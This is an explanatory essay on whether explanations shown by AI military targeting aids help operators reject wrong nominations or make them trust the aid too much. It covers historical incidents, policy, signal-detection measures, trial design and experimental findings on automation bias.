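# Do explanations in targeting aids help operators catch errors or make them trust too much?

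## What the operator decides and what an explanation adds

A targeting aid is software that detects, labels or nominates possible military targets for a person to accept or reject. Armed forces have used simpler software of this kind for decades. For example, computers in air-defence systems have long helped crews detect objects in the sky, as Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) note in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. Those older programs followed fixed rules and gave the same output for the same input. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large collections of images and other data, and operators often cannot trace how an input led to an output. Some designers therefore add an explanation to the label, meaning anything on the display that shows why the aid made this nomination. An explanation might help operators catch the aid's errors, but it might also make them trust the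 aid too much.

### One nomination, from sensor to decision

A drone films a vehicle parked at the edge of a wood. The aid runs the image through a classifier, a model trained on many labelled examples, which draws a box around the vehicle, labels it "missile launcher" and attaches a number, say 0.87. Larger systems combine the image with radar returns, intercepted radio signals or earlier sightings at the same place, and base the nomination on this "fused data".

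Before the software shows an operator anything, someone has chosen a threshold, the score below which it discards a detection. With a low threshold, the software finds more of the real launchers but also mistakes more lorries for launchers. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) suggest in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Israel's use of its Lavender system in Gaza reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted more than any inability of operators to check.

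The operator, who may be an imagery analyst, a gunner or a member of a strike cell, now sees the vehicle, the box, the label and whatever else the designers chose to show. The operator can accept or reject the nomination. Some procedures also allow holding it and asking for another look.

The effect of accepting a nomination depends on the operator's post. A gunner who accepts may fire at once. An analyst who accepts passes the nomination into a longer cycle in which, according to Nadibaidze and colleagues, various people analyse, track, vet and approve the target. Those later stages can catch a mistake, though a colleague who receives "missile launcher, confirmed by analyst" has less reason to check carefully than the analyst had. Rejecting a real launcher leaves it free to fire, and accepting a lorry as a launcher may kill its driver. The correct rejection rate, the share of wrong nominations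 that operators reject, measures how well they catch errors. It needs a companion measure, d′, because an operator who rejected every nomination would have a perfect correct rejection rate.

Several armed forces put operators in roughly this position in 2026. The most widely used system is probably the US military's Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. The reporter Katrina Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command uses it and that it supports the campaign against Iran, with both computer vision and a large language model. Kahn and colleagues add Israel's Gospel and Lavender, which generated targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva, which combine battlefield sensor data to produce recommendations. Nadibaidze and colleagues warn that outsiders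 without privileged access can seldom establish what part such software plays in a particular strike. There is also much less documentation of what reasons, if any, operators see beside the recommendations than of the fact that they receive them.

### What the display can add

Five additions come up again and again:

- A highlighted image region is a coloured overlay on the pixels that most influenced the label, for instance those of a long tube on the vehicle's back.
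- Reference images are pictures of known launchers, or of vehicles that people confuse with launchers, beside the new image.
- A written reason is a sentence or two of ordinary language, such as "eight-wheeled chassis with a raised tube".
- Source evidence is the list of images, intercepts and earlier sightings behind the nomination, with times and origins, which the operator can open and inspect.
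- A confidence score is the aid's own estimate that this particular nomination is right.

Unlike the rest, the score shows the operator how doubtful a nomination is but not where to look for an error. It is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 87 in 100 nominations scored 0.87 are correct. A model that is calibrated on desert imagery may not be on forest imagery.

None of these displays reproduces the calculation that led to the label. The law professor Scott Sullivan explains in the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) that a single output of a neural network can involve millions of operations, and that even a full record of them would make no sense to a human reader. Every explanation is therefore a simplification, and some are less faithful to the calculation than others. For example, a language model may produce the written reason after a separate classifier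 has chosen the label. The reason can then be fluent and correct about launchers in general but have little to do with why this vehicle received this label.

### Reliance, trust and their failures

Suppose that the vehicle is in fact a timber lorry, and that the aid has labelled it a missile launcher.

An operator relies on the aid when they accept a nomination because the aid made it. This behaviour is often sensible if the aid is good. Overtrust is an attitude, the belief that the aid is more dependable than it is. For example, an operator overtrusts an aid that confuses lorries with launchers one time in ten if they believe it almost never does. That belief may cause no harm for a whole shift if every nomination happens to be right.

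Overreliance is accepting wrong advice that the operator could have rejected. An operator who approves the strike when the logs are visible in the image is over-relying on the aid. If the image is so poor that no careful viewer could tell logs from a tube, approval is still an error but not overreliance, and the remedy is a better sensor or a rule against striking on such an image. An explanation can help an operator reject a wrong nomination only if it draws attention to evidence against the nomination, or leaves the operator time and reason to look for that evidence.

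Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for information. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on earlier reviews, divide its results into errors of commission and errors of omission. The operator who approves the lorry makes an error of commission. An operator who misses a real launcher at the far end of the same frame, because the aid raised no alert there, makes an error of omission. Explanations can directly affect only errors of commission, because the aid doesn't explain objects it never nominated.

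The problem persists even with good aids. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, according to which people made more of these errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But as they describe the comparison, the automation differed in both accuracy and consistency, so consistency may explain the difference in errors. Either way, an operator whose aid is nearly always right gets very little practice at rejecting its advice.

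Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which an operator discounts advice because a machine gave it, even when it is good. For example, an averse operator rejects the aid's nomination of a real launcher but would have accepted the same tip from a fellow analyst. Kahn and colleagues note that strong automation bias rules out aversion, but that an operator can be free of both.

### Two expectations

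The hope is that explanations let operators see mistakes. An explanation might show, as a label alone would not, that the system highlighted the shadow of the trees instead of the vehicle, or that the only supporting intercept is three weeks old. The operator then has grounds to reject the nomination. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made this case for the explainable AI research programme it started in 2016, saying that soldiers would need explanations to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" machine partners. Sullivan adds a legal argument. The law of armed conflict obliges an attacker to take feasible steps to verify that a target is a military objective, and a commander can hardly do so without knowing what information produced the nomination and how the system weighed it.

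Sceptics expect explanations to make any answer look sound. An aid that can produce a tidy justification for correctly identifying a launcher can usually produce one for mistaking a lorry for a launcher, and an operator who has read it may feel that the checking is done. The philosopher Wood (2024) gives a careful version of this view in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. He does not oppose explainable systems, but holds that explanations mainly serve engineers, who have to design the software and find out why it went wrong. Soldiers, in his view, need to predict when a system will work and when it will fail. They can learn that through training and long use, much as a handler comes to know a military animal without an explanation of its reasoning. Wood argues that explainability might even do damage by creating a first impression that soldiers can use the system with less risk of mistakes.

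Neither Sullivan nor Wood tested operators. Sullivan shows that commanders need access to the grounds for a nomination, but not that they will use it well. Wood assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems conservatively, accepting some missed targets to keep false ones few. If commanders set a looser threshold, more nominations are wrong, and it matters much more that operators can pick out the individual bad ones. Being able to predict how the system behaves in general does not give them that ability.

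Explanations should help operators catch errors if, in the time available, those for wrong nominations look different from those for right ones. If both are equally convincing, operators are more likely to just approve nominations faster. This difference can be observed for each display, and each side of the disagreement could well be right about some displays.

### Patriot and Vincennes

People have died because of both kinds of misplaced trust, with systems much older than today's explanatory displays. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which are ground-based missile systems, shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, and both crew were killed. The second, on 2 April, was a US Navy F/A-18, and its pilot was killed. The Patriot computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation (radar-seeking) missile, and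 the battery's crew fired in what they believed was self-defence. The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and that after a short delay the computer would probably have reclassified the track. In a 2005 review, the US Defense Science Board also described largely automatic operation and crews trained to trust the software, and it recommended more operator control. But neither body blamed trust alone. The British investigators also listed overly broad classification criteria, a probable fault in the Tornado's identification transponder and the battery's poor communications, and the Defense Science Board criticised identification equipment and coordination between units. A crew with seconds to act and little outside information had few ways to discover that the label was wrong, so "overreliance" in the strict sense covers only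 part of what happened.

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present this as the reverse case, in which the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the output. The Navy's investigation, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, only partly supports this account. Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported one that was descending towards the ship and sending a military code. The screen did not label the aircraft an airliner, so the crew had to work out its identity from the readings while the ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats. The investigators pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data. The crew therefore disregarded good system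 data, but as far as the inquiry shows, they did not do so because it came from a machine, as algorithm aversion would require. In his endorsement of the report, Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for a study of whether the large shared screens could show that a contact was ascending or descending.

### What official texts require

US policy rests on the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. Its guidelines aim to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. In its summary of the earlier 2012 version, the Federation of American Scientists lists "human-machine interaction failures" among the causes of such failures. The 2023 directive's best-known rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use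 of force. Wood cites the directive as treating explainability as a relevant factor.

The directive is under revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon to ask what would protect human judgment if the new version sped up fielding or shortened testing. The deadline fell in early September. The U.S. Department of War's *DoW Issuances* list still carried the January 2023 text in mid-August, and it is unclear whether the department has issued a new version since.

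How far the directive applies to an operator who accepts or rejects nominations is also disputed. Its central category is weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention, which a targeting aid does not do. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. The accept-or-reject step may be temporary. According to a June 2026 Bloomberg report, carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military's targeting doctrine, revised in April, says that humans currently initiate actions and envisions later systems in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions.

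Practice also lags behind existing guidance. For an October 2026 report, the US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

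The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a nonbinding US-led statement from 2023, addresses the operator more directly. It calls on states to train the people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits, can make judgments in context and are able "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to the latest count in Kahn and colleagues. Sullivan complains in the Lieber Institute article that the declaration omits explainability and commits states only to "transparent and auditable" methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

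A United Nations group of governmental experts (GGE) has spent years on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts certain weapons. The group's provisional text of May 2025, as quoted by Kahn and colleagues, included a duty to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), from that December, kept wording on automation bias, with the caveat that nothing was agreed until everything was. Human Rights Watch (2026), commenting on a later draft, urged delegates to preserve its provisions on making weapons predictable, traceable and explainable. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

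The treaty's review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement and that delegates chose the word "develop" after some objected to "negotiate". The experts have two years to draft an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). On that timetable, nothing they write about automation bias will have treaty force before late 2028.

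## How to measure whether a display helps operators catch errors

A nomination is either right or wrong, and the operator either accepts or rejects it, so each decision has four possible outcomes. If the vehicle at the edge of the wood is a launcher, accepting the nomination is correct and rejecting it means a missed target. If the vehicle is a timber lorry, rejecting the nomination is correct and accepting it sends a wrong target on towards a strike.

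Two rates summarize these outcomes. H, the correct acceptance rate, is the share of right nominations that the operator accepts. F is the share of wrong nominations that the operator accepts, or one minus the correct rejection rate. An operator who rejects 60% of the wrong nominations therefore has an F of 0.40. Psychologists call H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, though the false alarms here are the operator's, not the aid's.

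A display that helps operators catch errors should lower F. But F also falls, along with H, when operators become more cautious without getting better at telling lorries from launchers.

### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory separates these two kinds of change. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain it in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. Each nomination strikes the operator as more or less convincing. Right nominations are more convincing on average, but the two groups overlap, since a launcher half hidden by trees can look less convincing than a lorry with a long load. The operator has a cut-off and accepts whatever lies above it. F can fall because the groups have moved further apart or because the cut-off has gone up. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures the gap between the groups, and response bias, written c, measures where the cut-off lies:

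d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Any spreadsheet can do the conversion. The same change in share changes z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%, so moving from 90% to 95% changes z almost three times as much as moving from 50% to 55%.

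A d′ of 0 means the operator can't tell right nominations from wrong ones. In Stanislaw and Todorov's example, someone who says yes to 93% of real signals and 31% of empty trials has a d′ of 2 and a c of −0.5. A negative c means the person leans towards saying yes. Some authors leave out the minus sign in the formula for c, which reverses its meaning, so comparing c across papers requires checking which formula each one uses.

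Distinguishing sensitivity from response bias matters for choosing a remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because their response bias changes, so remedies meant to restore sensitivity would fail.

The formulas assume that both groups follow bell curves and that the curves are equally wide. Yes-or-no answers are not enough to test these assumptions. If operators instead rate how sure they are from, say, one to six, each step on the scale gives its own pair of H and F, and together the pairs show whether the curves are equally wide.

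Small numbers of wrong nominations also make d′ hard to compare between operators. An operator who rejects every wrong nomination has an F of 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. A common fix replaces 0 with 0.5 divided by the number of wrong nominations, so F becomes 0.10 with five wrong nominations and 0.01 with fifty. Two operators who both reject every wrong nomination, and accept correct ones at the same rate, would then differ in d′ by about 1 because one saw more wrong nominations.

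### An operator who improves without catching more errors

Suppose an aid makes 100 nominations and 75 are right. Without an explanation, the operator accepts 80% of the right ones and rejects 60% of the wrong ones. With an explanation, the operator accepts 90% of the right ones and still rejects 60% of the wrong ones. The table gives average counts per 100 nominations, first for this aid and then for one that is right 95% of the time.

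| | 75% right, no explanation | 75% right, explanation | 95% right, no explanation | 95% right, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right nominations accepted | 60 | 67.5 | 76 | 85.5 |
| Right nominations rejected | 15 | 7.5 | 19 | 9.5 |
| Wrong nominations rejected | 15 | 15 | 3 | 3 |
| Wrong nominations accepted | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 82.5% | 79% | 88.5% |
| d′ | 1.09 | 1.53 | 1.09 | 1.53 |
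| c | −0.29 | −0.51 | −0.29 | −0.51 |

A manufacturer could honestly report that the explanation raised accuracy by 7.5 points and sensitivity by 0.44. Yet the same 10 wrong targets pass.

Sensitivity (d′) goes up because it increases when H rises as well as when F falls. The change in c affected how many wrong targets passed. If d′ had risen to 1.53 while c stayed at −0.29, the operator would have accepted about 86% of the right nominations and 32% of the wrong ones, and 8 wrong targets would have passed instead of 10. One reading is that the explanation helped the operator tell launchers from lorries but also made them more willing to accept nominations. Another is that it helped only with launchers, for instance by pointing out a tube that the operator had overlooked. A single pair of rates can't show which is true.

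The columns for the more accurate aid show that overall accuracy reveals little about whether operators catch errors. An operator who accepted every nomination without looking would be correct 95% of the time, more often than the careful operator with or without the explanation. Those columns probably also overstate the operator's performance, because they assume the operator still rejects 60% of wrong nominations when wrong nominations become rare.

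### Weighing a wrong strike against a missed target

Accuracy gives a wrong strike and a missed target the same weight. Few commanders would accept that as a general rule, although a launcher that escapes may also kill people.

In the worked example, the display with explanations does better however missed targets are weighed against wrong ones, because it halves the misses and doesn't change the number of wrong targets approved. It is useful for finding launchers. But the comparison is per nomination, and explanations may also change how fast operators work. If operators review a quarter more nominations in the same time, they approve 12.5 wrong targets for every 10 they approved before.

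The choice is harder when both rates rise. Suppose a display raises H by 10 points and F by 5. Over 1,000 nominations from the aid that is right 75% of the time, operators accept 75 more real targets and 12.5 more wrong ones, so the display is worth having only if a wrong strike is less than 6 times as bad as a missed target. With the aid that is right 95% of the time, they accept 95 more real targets and 2.5 more wrong ones, and the limit rises to 38 times. The same display is therefore easier to justify with a better aid, even though operators are just as likely to accept any given wrong nomination.

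An evaluator can also use H and F to estimate how many missed targets an operator seems to treat as equal in harm to one wrong strike. To minimize total harm, an operator should require stronger evidence before accepting a nomination when wrong nominations are more common or wrong strikes are more harmful. Under the theory's assumptions, the implied number of missed targets is e^(c × d′) multiplied by the number of right nominations per wrong one. In the example with 75 right nominations, that is about 2.2 without the explanation and 1.4 with it. For the more accurate aid, the figures are about 14 and 9. The calculation assumes that operators know roughly how often the aid errs, and the results should not be read as a statement of their values. Still, a commander who was satisfied with the old balance would want to know that a new display had shifted it.

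### Trust, agreement, accuracy and preference

Developers often report easier measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice, all of which included at least one objective measure of appropriate reliance. Even among these, 16 reported overall accuracy and eight reported how often people agreed with the system.

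Trust ratings measure operators' attitudes, not what they do with a particular nomination. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment with students in which trust, usability ratings and correct acceptances rose when the display showed more reasoning, but the correct rejection rate did not.

As a measure, user preference has the same weakness as trust. An operator may prefer a display because it makes the work quicker or more pleasant, which are real advantages. But operators rarely know which of their own approvals were mistaken, so they cannot reliably judge whether the display helped them find mistakes.

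The agreement rate at least records behaviour, but it mixes correct acceptances with wrong ones. In the worked example, the operator without an explanation agrees with 70 of 100 nominations, 60 right and 10 wrong. Another operator could reach 70 by accepting 45 right ones and all 25 wrong ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that agreement does not distinguish an operator who followed the aid from one who would have reached the same answer alone.

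### Comparing judgments before and after advice

Researchers deal with that last problem by asking participants to judge each case twice, once before seeing the system's advice and once after. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 did this.

The crudest measure from this design is the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the participant changes to the system's answer. It rises when people follow advice, whether the advice is good or bad. Weight of advice, used for numerical estimates, has the same limitation. It measures how far a person moves toward the system's estimate, as a fraction of the initial gap. If an operator counts three vehicles, the aid reports seven and the operator settles on six, the weight of advice is 0.75, whether there were actually three vehicles or seven.

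Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took account of who was right. Their two measures, as *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates them, are:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR): among cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person changed to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR): among cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

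*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that a perfect user would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. RSR is the measure that concerns catching errors. According to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023), explanations affected RAIR in Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment but had no significant effect on RSR.

These measures improve on agreement, but RSR leaves out cases where the operator's first judgment and the aid's label are both wrong, which matter a great deal for targeting. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) counts only cases of initial disagreement, because initial agreement is not a clear sign of reliance. Suppose that the operator, before seeing the aid's labels, correctly identifies 15 of 25 lorries and mistakes the other 10 for launchers. The aid then labels all 25 as launchers. With either of two displays, the operator keeps 12 of the 15 correct judgments,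 so RSR is 80% for both. But one display draws attention to the logs on six of the 10 lorries the operator had misjudged, and the operator rejects those six as targets. With the other display, the operator corrects none of the 10. The operator therefore accepts seven wrong targets with the first display and 13 with the second.

An explanation may be most valuable when it exposes a mistake that both the aid and the operator made. Raees and Papangelis list this outcome in a table of all eight combinations of first judgment, advice and final decision, and mark it "N/A" under Schemmer and colleagues' scheme. A simple correct rejection rate counts it, but also counts cases where the operator rejected the lorry by luck or for a bad reason. That is why some researchers wanted to record both the first judgment and the final decision.

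Asking operators for a first judgment also changes their task, because they normally see a nomination with its label attached. Operators who must judge the bare image first have searched for evidence before the aid could influence them, so they may resist a wrong label better than they would in service. A trial can include this procedure as an extra condition, but the results do not carry over to a display that shows the label at once.

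Papers use "overreliance" for different fractions, so readers should also check the denominator. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides the number of right first decisions changed to wrong ones by the number of initial disagreements. *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, uses the term for how often participants agreed with a wrong prediction, which corresponds to F. If the operator above also disagreed at first with 15 right nominations, the three abandoned judgments would be 10% of all initial disagreements but 20% of those in which the operator was right.

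*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task and gets the highest expected payoff. It divides people's shortfall into the loss from following the advice too often or too seldom and the loss from failing to tell which cases call for following it. This suits targeting well, because a display can reduce one loss and increase the other. The method requires someone to state the payoffs, including a number for the harm of a wrong strike, which armed forces may be reluctant to write down. Running the analysis with several plausible numbers would at least show whether the choice of display depends on them.

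### Steps of a trial

The organisers should choose the outcome before they collect any data. To measure whether operators catch errors, they should use the correct rejection rate and set a limit on how far H may fall. For example, they might adopt the explanation only if the correct rejection rate rises by a stated amount and H drops by no more than three points. A team that measures trust, speed, accuracy, d′ and RSR and chooses its outcome afterwards will nearly always find something that improved.

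The control group should see the same nominations with the same box and label, but without the reasons. A trial that compares a complete new display with no aid can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the label. Either both groups should see confidence scores or the scores should form a separate condition. It also helps to have some operators judge the images with no aid, because their results show how many of the wrong nominations a careful viewer could have rejected.

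Next, the organisers plant wrong nominations in the series. These planted errors should be of the kinds the aid really makes, such as long loads, decoys, shadows or vehicles from a region its training images did not cover. Each should come with the explanation the aid itself produced, because a researcher who writes explanations by hand may make the flaw more obvious than it would be in service. Seven of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used a simulated system instead of a real one.

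The student experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues used software that recommended vehicles for missions. Its wrong recommendations came from overlooking a relevant condition, miscalculating its effect, or both. In 10% of the trials where the recommendation was right, the display also contained such a mistake, but one too small to change the answer. This design is worth copying because participants couldn't assume that any mistake on the display made the recommendation wrong. Similarly, an aid may correctly identify a launcher but also highlight some irrelevant branches, and an operator who rejects the identification for that reason has not caught an error.

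Operators learn how often to expect errors, and those who find a quarter of nominations wrong will look harder than those who find one in twenty wrong. A trial with many planted errors can therefore compare displays efficiently but probably overstates how many errors operators would catch in service. One compromise is to run most of the trial with extra errors and a smaller part at the aid's natural error rate. Telling participants after each decision whether they were right also teaches them how often to expect errors, so the organisers should not do so unless the operational system would.

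The participants should be trained operators. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and about half acknowledged this as a limitation. An imagery analyst could immediately check an explanation that mentions the wheel spacing of a launcher's chassis, but a novice may not know what the spacing should be, which would make the explanation useless to them. Trained people may also approve the aid's recommendations faster. The operators also need to practice with the aid, including on examples of its mistakes, until their performance stops changing, so that the trial doesn't measure how quickly they learn a new screen.

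Finally, the test should run at operational pace, with the usual time limit and other duties, and last a realistic length of time. A study by Zhang and colleagues shows why length matters. Its 47 participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation with the help of a model's prediction. Each block of five biographies contained exactly one wrong prediction. Among those who did everything in one sitting, agreement with the wrong prediction rose from about 45% at the start to nearly 60% in the last block, according to the fitted trend, while time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. The researchers expected short, separate sessions to help, but they did not, perhaps because participants found so many sessions annoying. With about a dozen people in each of four groups, the study is too small to support firm conclusions about explanations, but it suggests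 that a ten-minute trial would make almost any display look better than it is. Organisers can use the same block design to see whether the correct rejection rate falls during a shift.

### How many wrong nominations the trial needs

Only wrong nominations carry information about the correct rejection rate, so they determine the size of the trial. Suppose that operators reject 60% of wrong nominations without the explanation, and that the organisers would want to know about a rise to 75%. They accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The usual formula for comparing two shares gives

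n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.15² ≈ 150

wrong nominations in each condition. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

If the aid is wrong 5% of the time and nobody plants errors, 150 wrong nominations require 3,000 nominations per condition, or 6,000 for the two groups. At 25 seconds each, one condition takes about 21 hours of decisions. If a quarter of the nominations are wrong, 600 per condition are enough. Smaller improvements require far more data to detect. A rise from 60% to 70% needs about 350 wrong nominations per condition, and a rise from 60% to 65% needs nearly 1,500, which at a 5% error rate means more than 29,000 nominations. If a small trial shows no significant difference in rejections, it may have included too few errors to detect one.

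The formula assumes that all judgments are independent, but judgments by the same operator are not. A suspicious operator rejects most lorries and a hurried one accepts most of them, so a thirtieth judgment from one person adds less information than a first judgment from someone new. The standard correction multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong nominations each operator judges and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how alike one person's judgments are. If each operator judges 30 wrong nominations and ρ is 0.1 (an assumed value), the multiplier is 3.9. The trial then needs about 585 judgments of wrong nominations per condition, which takes 20 operators instead of five. Giving each operator more nominations soon stops helping. With this ρ, the trial needs at least 15 operators per condition, however many nominations each one judges.

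A trial needs fewer people if each operator uses both displays, on different images, with half the operators starting on each display. Each operator's general suspicion then affects both conditions alike and largely cancels out. But operators who learn from the explanations where the aid goes wrong will still know this when they switch to the display without explanations, which makes the difference between the displays look smaller than it is.

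Using too few images causes the same problem as using too few operators. If 40 analysts all judge the same five lorries, the trial has 200 judgments but only five examples of the aid's errors, and one lorry with an especially helpful explanation could decide the result. Organisers therefore need many different wrong nominations as well as many operators, and their analysis should allow for differences among both. A short pilot can give a first estimate of ρ and of how much the images vary.

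## What experiments on identifying targets and approving strikes found

An explanation that raises trust in a targeting aid helps operators who have been rejecting good advice and harms those who have been accepting bad advice. Its effect therefore depends partly on how people treat an aid that gives only a label. Researchers have tested this on adults in nine countries, American and Australian officer cadets, and university students, with widely differing results. In one experiment most participants deferred to random advice, and in another the labels made no measurable difference. In two further studies, from 2003 and 2026, the aid also gave reasons.

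### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wing tip and tail. They first practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten test images, which showed only part of the aircraft. The last five completely hid one of the three features, so even a careful viewer could not confirm the answer.

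After each first answer, an adviser usually gave its own identification, and the participant could then keep or change the answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. The adviser never explained its advice.

People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Random advice should contradict the first answer about half the time, so people probably switched in nearly half of the rounds where it did. Participants with no correct practice answers switched more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Harder images raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage points.

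The sentence about testing is the closest thing in this experiment to an explanation, since it gave participants information about the adviser beyond its label. On average it raised switching by less than two points. It made little difference to people whose general trust in AI was below the median, but people with more trust switched considerably more often when told the algorithm had finished its testing. The sentence misled them, because the well-tested adviser was wrong about as often as the untested one.

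Horowitz and Kahn focused mainly on what people knew about AI. Their statistical model predicts switching in 20% of rounds for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They attribute the higher rate in the middle group to people who know a little about AI trusting it too much. But some of those switches corrected mistakes, so the higher rate alone is not evidence of automation bias. The appendix has a result that comes closer to measuring judgment: among people who had done poorly in practice, those with more AI background more often switched in the right direction, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%.

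The participants were also very bad at the task. During practice, with unlimited time, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public can stand in for the fairly junior personnel who would identify aircraft, but those personnel would need to be much better than these participants to do the job.

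### The same task at West Point

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets were taking a required course in international relations and received a small bonus towards their grade. The researchers compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as these civilians. The rates are 14% and 23% in the paper's summary tables but 6.5% and 11.6% in its text, though the ratio is similar in both.

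Kahn and colleagues then looked at AI advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check every feature against a guide. In a regression limited to rounds with wrong advice, civilians followed it 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%. The paper also reports rates about half as high, 9.0% for civilians (143 of 1,592 rounds) and 3.9% for cadets (20 of 516), and describes these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, the totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, whether or not it agreed with the participant. Four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, so over five easy rounds each, 702 civilians would have received it about 1,560 times and 236 cadets about 524 times. Only about half of those rounds involved wrong advice, and counting only those raises the rates to about 18% and 8%, close to the regression results.

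Kahn and colleagues report that civilians rejected right advice in 45.1% of rounds and cadets in 44.4%, and conclude that people discounted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. But they counted anyone who did not switch to the right advice as rejecting it. If the totals include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, many of these participants had no reason to switch. The cadets were right 77% of the time during practice, so most of their apparent rejections may have been agreement. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of algorithm aversion.

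The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often is more secure, and it remains when the researchers adjust for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. The cause is less clear. Kahn and colleagues think that military education and AI-specific training probably contributed, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at identifying the aircraft than the civilians, who scored 52% in practice, and someone who knows what the tail should look like can see that the adviser is wrong. Adjusting for practice scores does not remove this difference, because a score out of five is too rough a measure of skill. The civilians also took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. The cadets were warier of AI's abilities as well, since more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while among the civilians those who agreed clearly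 outnumbered those who did not.

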